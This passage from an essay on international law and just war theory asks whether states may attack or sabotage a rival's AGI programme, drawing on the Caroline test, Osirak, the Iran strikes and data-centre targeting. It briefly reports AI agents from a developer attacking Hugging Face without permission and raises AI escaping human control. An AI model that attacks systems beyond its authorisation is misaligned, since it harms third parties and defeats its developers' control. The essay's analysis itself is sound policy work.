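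A threshold for inspection would need much less certainty than one for attack. Suppose analysts think there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival has made a breakthrough, as in the earlier example with one indicator. Suppose also that inspectors would detect a real breakthrough 90 per cent of the time, and would wrongly report one 5 per cent of the time when there was none. If they found nothing, the chance of a breakthrough would fall to about 4 per cent. If they reported one, it would rise to about 89 per cent. If the rival were attacked without an inspection, there would be a 70 per cent chance that it had made no breakthrough.

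These figures depend on the rival letting inspectors see the right sites. Inspectors would learn much less about a secret data centre from visiting the declared ones, and the rival would want similar access in return. Inspections would therefore probably have to begin with a few large sites in each country, where inspectors could compare their findings with satellite images and chip purchases.

The two governments have taken a first step towards discussing such things. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*). The names may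 differ only for diplomatic reasons, but the two sides would need to agree on which systems they were discussing before they could agree on a red line.

An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if an AI system attacked foreign computers without its developer's permission, although it does not limit what either country builds. OpenAI took four days to connect the reported attack on Hugging Face with its own agents. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, Beijing might have spent those days wondering whether Washington had ordered it.

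A denial from Washington alone would not settle the matter, since a government that had ordered the attack would deny it too. The denial would be more believable if the American company gave Chinese experts records to compare with those of the damaged systems. Companies may be reluctant to hand over such records, and American officials may worry about revealing weaknesses to China. The two governments would do better to agree in advance on what to share during an incident.

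## Whether international law and just war theory would permit an attack

If talks failed and a government still wanted to attack, it would need a legal justification. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter requires states to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against each other's territory or political independence. *Just War and the Responsibility to Protect* (Beach, 2005) explains the Charter's two exceptions. A state may defend itself, and the Security Council may authorise action against a threat to the peace.

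The Security Council would not help the United States or China against the other. It can act on a threat before anyone has attacked, so in principle it could order force against an AGI programme. But both countries are permanent members, and either could veto the decision.

### Self-defence and the *Caroline*

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Building an AI system is not an armed attack. On the strictest reading, a state has to wait until an attack begins, whatever it has learned about its rival's plans.

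Many lawyers think a state may act slightly before it is attacked, and they usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. In December 1837 British forces crossed the border at night, set the ship on fire and sent it towards Niagara Falls. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, protested in 1841 that Britain had to show a necessity "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". *A Return to the Caroline Correspondence, 1838–1842* (2017), a law lecture handout, reprints his protest.

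He also asked whether the British could have warned the people on board, waited for daylight or simply seized the ship. Similarly, a data centre's attacker would have to explain why it had not first demanded a halt, or why it had destroyed the building when cutting the power would have been enough.

Some lawyers doubt that one diplomatic exchange from before the Charter can settle the law today. Humphrey Waldock, a British judge who became president of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), gave a good reason for keeping Webster's test. He argued that if an attack is plainly imminent and the United Nations has failed to act, it would be a travesty to make the victim wait for a first and "perhaps fatal blow".

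Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. In 2003 the ICJ rejected the United States' claim that its attacks on Iranian oil platforms in the 1980s were self-defence. The court found no evidence that the United States had complained to Iran about military activity on the platforms, which suggested that Washington had not thought the attacks necessary. A government that bombed a rival's laboratory without first raising its concerns would have the same difficulty showing that its attack was necessary.

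Article 2(4) also prohibits threats of force. The ICJ said in 1996 that threatening force is unlawful if using it in the same circumstances would be. A government that publicly promised to bomb any rival that reached AGI could therefore break the law even if it never attacked. Neither a private exercise of the kind Stokes recommends nor a warning of economic sanctions would be a threat of force.

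### Wider readings of imminence

The Bush administration argued for a looser test in its National Security Strategy of 2002, a year after the attacks of 11 September. It said that the idea of an imminent threat had to be adapted to enemies who could strike without visibly mobilising. It also said that the case for acting first grew stronger as the threat grew, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". The administration was concerned with terrorists and hostile states with weapons of mass destruction, but an official could apply the same reasoning to AGI.

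After the invasion of Iraq, the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, asked a panel of 16 prominent figures to examine the rules. The panel's report, the United Nations' *A more secure world* (2004), accepts that a state may act alone against an imminent attack if nothing else would stop it and the response is proportionate. If the danger is more distant, the state must take its evidence to the Security Council. The report argues that if the Council refuses, there will still be time for negotiation, deterrence and containment. The panel feared that letting one state attack preventively would mean letting all states do so. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Addresses Global Security Issues* blurs the distinction between imminent and distant threats by saying that the final decision on pre-emptive strikes rests with the Council.

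The panel's answer assumes that a distant danger leaves time for other responses. Someone who believed that a rival would gain a permanent advantage within weeks would dispute this, and a Chinese or American veto would stop the Council from acting. But the panel's objection to unilateral preventive attacks does not depend on the Council working well, and it would apply if Washington and Beijing each claimed the right to bomb the other's laboratories.

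Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a more flexible approach in 2012. He wrote 16 principles on self-defence against armed groups such as al-Qaeda. To judge whether an attack is imminent, a government should consider:

- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- the probability of an attack
- whether the attack would belong to a continuing pattern of armed activity
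- how much harm it would probably do
- whether there will be another chance to prevent it with less harm to bystanders

A government need not know where or exactly how the enemy will attack, but it must have a reasonable and objective basis for expecting the attack. Britain and Australia adopted these principles in 2017. Critics replied that the principles reflect what powerful states believe the law should be, whereas customary law depends on the practice of all states.

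An official worried about AGI could rely heavily on the last two factors, because the harm might be enormous and the chance to stop it might soon disappear. The other three would count against an attack on a rival that had threatened nobody. The factors also help to decide whether an armed attack is imminent, so no other kind of loss can substitute for one. Fearon's declining state attacks because it fears harsher terms later. That fear would not justify war under any of these legal standards, except perhaps the American strategy of 2002.

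### How governments judged Osirak and Iran

The UN Security Council debated Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor within days. Israel claimed it had defended itself against a nuclear threat to its existence. In the Council's *2282nd Meeting* (1981), Britain replied that there had been no armed attack and no "instant or overwhelming necessity". Uganda argued that months of planning and rehearsal were inconsistent with Webster's test. Uganda's argument was weaker, because a government may rehearse for years what it would do in an emergency.

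Spain said that allowing preventive attacks would let a state act as "judge, party and policeman" towards another country. China called the Israeli argument "gangster logic", because it would permit an attack on any factory that Israel imagined was working against it. A Chinese official who proposed bombing American data centres would have to explain why China no longer held this position.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 487* (1981) unanimously condemned the raid and recognised both every state's right to develop technology for peaceful purposes and Iraq's entitlement to redress. The United States voted in favour but gave a narrower reason than most. According to the record of the Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981), the American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said that Israel had broken the Charter because it had not exhausted peaceful means. Her reasoning leaves room to argue that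 a strike would be lawful once diplomacy had failed.

Many delegates stressed that international inspectors had found nothing wrong at Osirak. No inspectors visit AI laboratories, so a government accused of misusing AGI would lack the best evidence Iraq had in its defence. But the absence of inspections is not a threat of force, so its rival would still need evidence of a coming attack.

The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) contrasts the Osirak strike with Israel's first strike in 1967, which many considered justified because Arab governments had mobilised and imposed a blockade. It adds that the norm against preventive force began to weaken after the Cold War.

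The Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 support that view to some extent. Israel argued that it was already in an armed conflict with Iran and that Iran's nuclear and missile programmes were an imminent threat to its existence. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel, so its case depended on Israel's. Critics such as the international lawyer Marko Milanovic answered that Israel would have to show that Iran had decided to attack it, not just that Iran might obtain a bomb. China and Russia condemned the strikes, while the G7 countries affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. The Security Council adopted no resolution condemning the strikes, although in 1981 it had condemned Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in Resolution 487.

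When the war resumed in February 2026, President Trump again spoke of imminent threats. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said Israel had been about to attack Iran, which would then have hit American forces. By this argument, an ally's planned attack creates the emergency that justifies joining it. A government could use similar reasoning over AI by preparing to bomb a rival's laboratories and then citing the retaliation it expected. Webster's test would rule this out if the government could avoid the retaliation by calling off its own attack.

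Western support for Israel may show that governments now tolerate preventive attacks more than they did in 1981. It is weaker evidence that the law has changed, because Israel and the United States still claimed self-defence against an imminent threat, and many states rejected the claim. Washington and Beijing are not at war with each other, so neither could argue, as Israel and the United States did, that an attack was part of an existing conflict.

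### A rival that has AGI but has threatened nobody

| Standard | Would it permit an attack? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Article 51, read strictly | No | The rival begins an armed attack |
| *Caroline* | No | An attack is about to begin and nothing milder would stop it |
| High-level Panel | No, unless the Security Council approves | An imminent attack, or the Council's approval |
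| Bethlehem's principles | Almost certainly not | Good evidence that an attack is coming and that this is the last real chance to stop it |
| 2002 US strategy | Possibly | Evidence of hostile aims would strengthen the case |

Preparation to use the system against another state is the fact most likely to change the answer. Suppose the United States learned that China had ordered an AI system to disable American nuclear command networks the next morning. If no warning or defensive measure could stop this, Webster's test would probably permit an American attack, or a Chinese one if the roles were reversed. Merely drawing up such a plan would not be enough, since armed forces plan for many wars they never fight.

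Even then, the response would have to be limited to what was needed to stop the attack. Destroying the computers about to launch it might be lawful, but destroying the rest of the country's AI industry probably would not be. If the rival had already copied the system to unknown sites, the responding state would also struggle to show that bombing any one site was necessary.

### Sabotage and cyberattack

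Little legal writing deals directly with attacks on an AI programme in peacetime. The closest study, the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, predates the current debate. It is a chapter by Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen about cyber sabotage of China's AI effort. Its abstract (barnoldlaw 2023, in *Sabotage*) begins with the threat that this effort poses to American security. Corn and Jensen conclude that most cyber operations, including many that disrupt their targets, would not amount to a use of force. In those cases the attacker would not need to claim self-defence, though other rules would still apply.

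Lawyers usually decide whether a cyberattack is a use of force by comparing its scale and effects with those of a physical attack. Secretly corrupting training data so that a model performs badly would probably not qualify. Making thousands of chips overheat and burn might qualify, and so might causing a power failure that killed hospital patients. Planting explosives would be a use of force even if the saboteurs stayed hidden. The boundary is uncertain because governments avoid defining it. Many lawyers think the Stuxnet worm was a use of force against Iran, but Corn and Jensen note that no state has said so.

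The ICJ distinguishes an armed attack, which permits self-defence, from less serious uses of force, which do not. The United States rejects this distinction and claims a right of self-defence against any illegal use of force. By the American standard, China could answer with force if American sabotage destroyed its chips, as long as the response was necessary and proportionate.

Milder sabotage may still be unlawful intervention, which means coercing another state over matters it is entitled to decide for itself. Technology policy is normally one of these matters. It is less clear whether secretly spoiling a training run coerces a government that does not know it has happened. Some states, such as France, would also call the operation a violation of sovereignty. Britain does not accept sovereignty as a separate rule in cyberspace and, according to Lawfare, relies instead on a broad principle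 of non-intervention. The operation could therefore break both rules, one or perhaps neither, depending on which view of the law is right.

Copying model weights without damaging anything is legally the easiest option. International law has no general ban on peacetime espionage, although the spies would be breaking the target country's laws.

A state may sometimes respond to an illegal act with a normally illegal act of its own, provided that it does not use force. But building AGI breaks no international rule, so this would not apply. A plea of necessity might apply instead. It can excuse an illegal act, though again not the use of force, if the act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril". In 1997 the ICJ accepted that even a distant danger could count as imminent if it was certain to happen.

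That plea might fit an AI system about to escape human control better than one that would make a rival richer. But few experts could honestly call such a disaster certain. The plea also fails if the state making it contributed to the danger, which would be a problem for a government racing to build the same technology.

### Commercial data centres in wartime

Most recent legal writing on data centres concerns wars that have already started. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains the test for a lawful target, which applies equally to the aggressor and the victim. The data centre must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it must bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

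A data centre that processes military intelligence would make an effective contribution to military action. The site itself has to serve the armed forces or be almost certain to do so, so a contract between its owner and the army would not be enough, nor would having trained a military AI system in the past. A laboratory that had just finished training AGI would therefore still be a civilian site if nobody was using it, or was about to use it, for military purposes. If the laboratory was running copies of the AGI to search for enemy submarines, it could be a lawful target in a war.

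Attackers must establish that a site is a military target before they strike it, and in case of doubt they must treat it as civilian. Iranian state television said that Iran had hit Amazon's data centres to identify their role in supporting the enemy, but the law requires an attacker to identify that role first. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls the attacks likely war crimes. Just Security considers the public evidence insufficient for a definite judgement, because outsiders do not know whether any army was using the sites. This is hard to find out because the Pentagon uses both Google's ordinary cloud and separate, isolated networks, as The Intercept (2026) reports.

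Attacking a lawful target may still be unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Lawyers disagree about how to count this harm when military and civilian servers share a building. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military target, so they do not count the loss of the civilian servers inside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross does count it, and would also expect an attacker to use a more precise method if one was feasible. All three would count deaths caused by the loss of medical services, but not the inconvenience of being unable to use a banking app.

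The United States' own approach would therefore make it easier to lawfully attack American data centres that served both the Pentagon and ordinary customers from the same building. Governments can reduce this danger by keeping military work in separate facilities, as South Korea does.

The people inside a data centre need a separate assessment. *Clouds of war*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that civilians lose their protection if they take a direct part in hostilities, and that this raises a question about the status of data-centre staff. An engineer who guides an AI system during a battle might be taking a direct part, but one who improves a general-purpose model almost certainly is not. Killing AI researchers to slow a programme would therefore be very hard to defend.

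### Walzer's test for striking first

The philosopher Michael Walzer thought Webster's test was too strict. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argued that a state may strike first if an enemy has shown a clear intent to injure it and is actively preparing to do so, and if waiting would greatly increase the risk. Walzer believed that Israel met these conditions in 1967, even though Egypt may not have been about to attack.

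A rival's AGI could meet Walzer's third condition, since waiting might mean losing the ability to respond. Possessing AGI would not meet the other two, which are intent to injure and preparation. Boasting about national greatness does not show intent to injure, and building data centres is poor evidence of preparation because businesses need them too. Training a system on the layout of another country's nuclear command network would be much better evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja claim that a bid for total dominance is itself aggression, but such a bid would meet Walzer's conditions only if the government making it had shown that it meant to use its power against others.

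Walzer rejected preventive war for two further reasons. Its defenders usually said that fighting early, before the balance of power shifted, would do less harm than fighting later. He answered that power shifts all the time, so acting on this argument would produce endless wars. He also thought that a state needs a better reason for killing people than a fear of what their government might do one day. On this view, it would be wrong to bomb Chinese or American engineers just because their work might make their country too strong.

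Walzer later softened this view a little. Writing about Iraq in 2002, he conceded that the gap between pre-emption and prevention might have narrowed, because some modern weapons leave no time to respond. He described the Osirak raid as an example people gave of a justified preventive strike, since the threat was not imminent but there was arguably no later chance to act. This is the best basis in his work for justifying an attack on AGI. But Osirak was one reactor in a country without nuclear weapons. Just war theory also requires a reasonable chance of success and harm in proportion to the good achieved, and an attack on a nuclear power's dispersed AI industry would probably fail both tests.

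### Buchanan and Keohane's case for prevention

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane defended some uses of preventive force in a 2004 article, *The Preventive Use of Force*. They argued that a government can wrong people by exposing them to a grave risk of sudden, massive harm, even before the harm is imminent. If so, stopping that government need not wrong it. Their theory gives equal weight to the basic rights of people in every country, including people the attack would endanger.

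"The Preventive Use of Force: A Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal" (2004), by Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, argues that states should not be trusted to judge alone whether a future threat justifies an attack. A government that wanted to attack would first have to present its evidence to the Security Council. After an attack, an impartial body would investigate whether the threat had been real, and the attackers would face penalties if it had not. Those who had opposed the attack would also have to answer for their advice. If the Council was deadlocked, a coalition of democracies might decide instead under similar rules.

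The argument for an attack applies most naturally to an AI project that is likely to escape human control, because it could endanger everyone, including its own country's citizens. But the attacking government would impose the same risk if it ran an equally dangerous project. The argument is much weaker against a well-controlled AGI that would only make the rival richer or more influential.

The accountability scheme would also be difficult to apply. Investigators could search Iraq for chemical weapons, but after an attack on AI they would have to decide whether a partly destroyed system had been AGI and whether its owner would have misused it. Beijing would not accept a ruling from a coalition of democracies that included its accuser, nor would Washington accept one from a coalition that China had chosen. The attacker might also refuse to pay, as Israel rejected Resolution 487 on the day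 it passed. The penalties would therefore have little effect unless a government had to deposit the money before it attacked.
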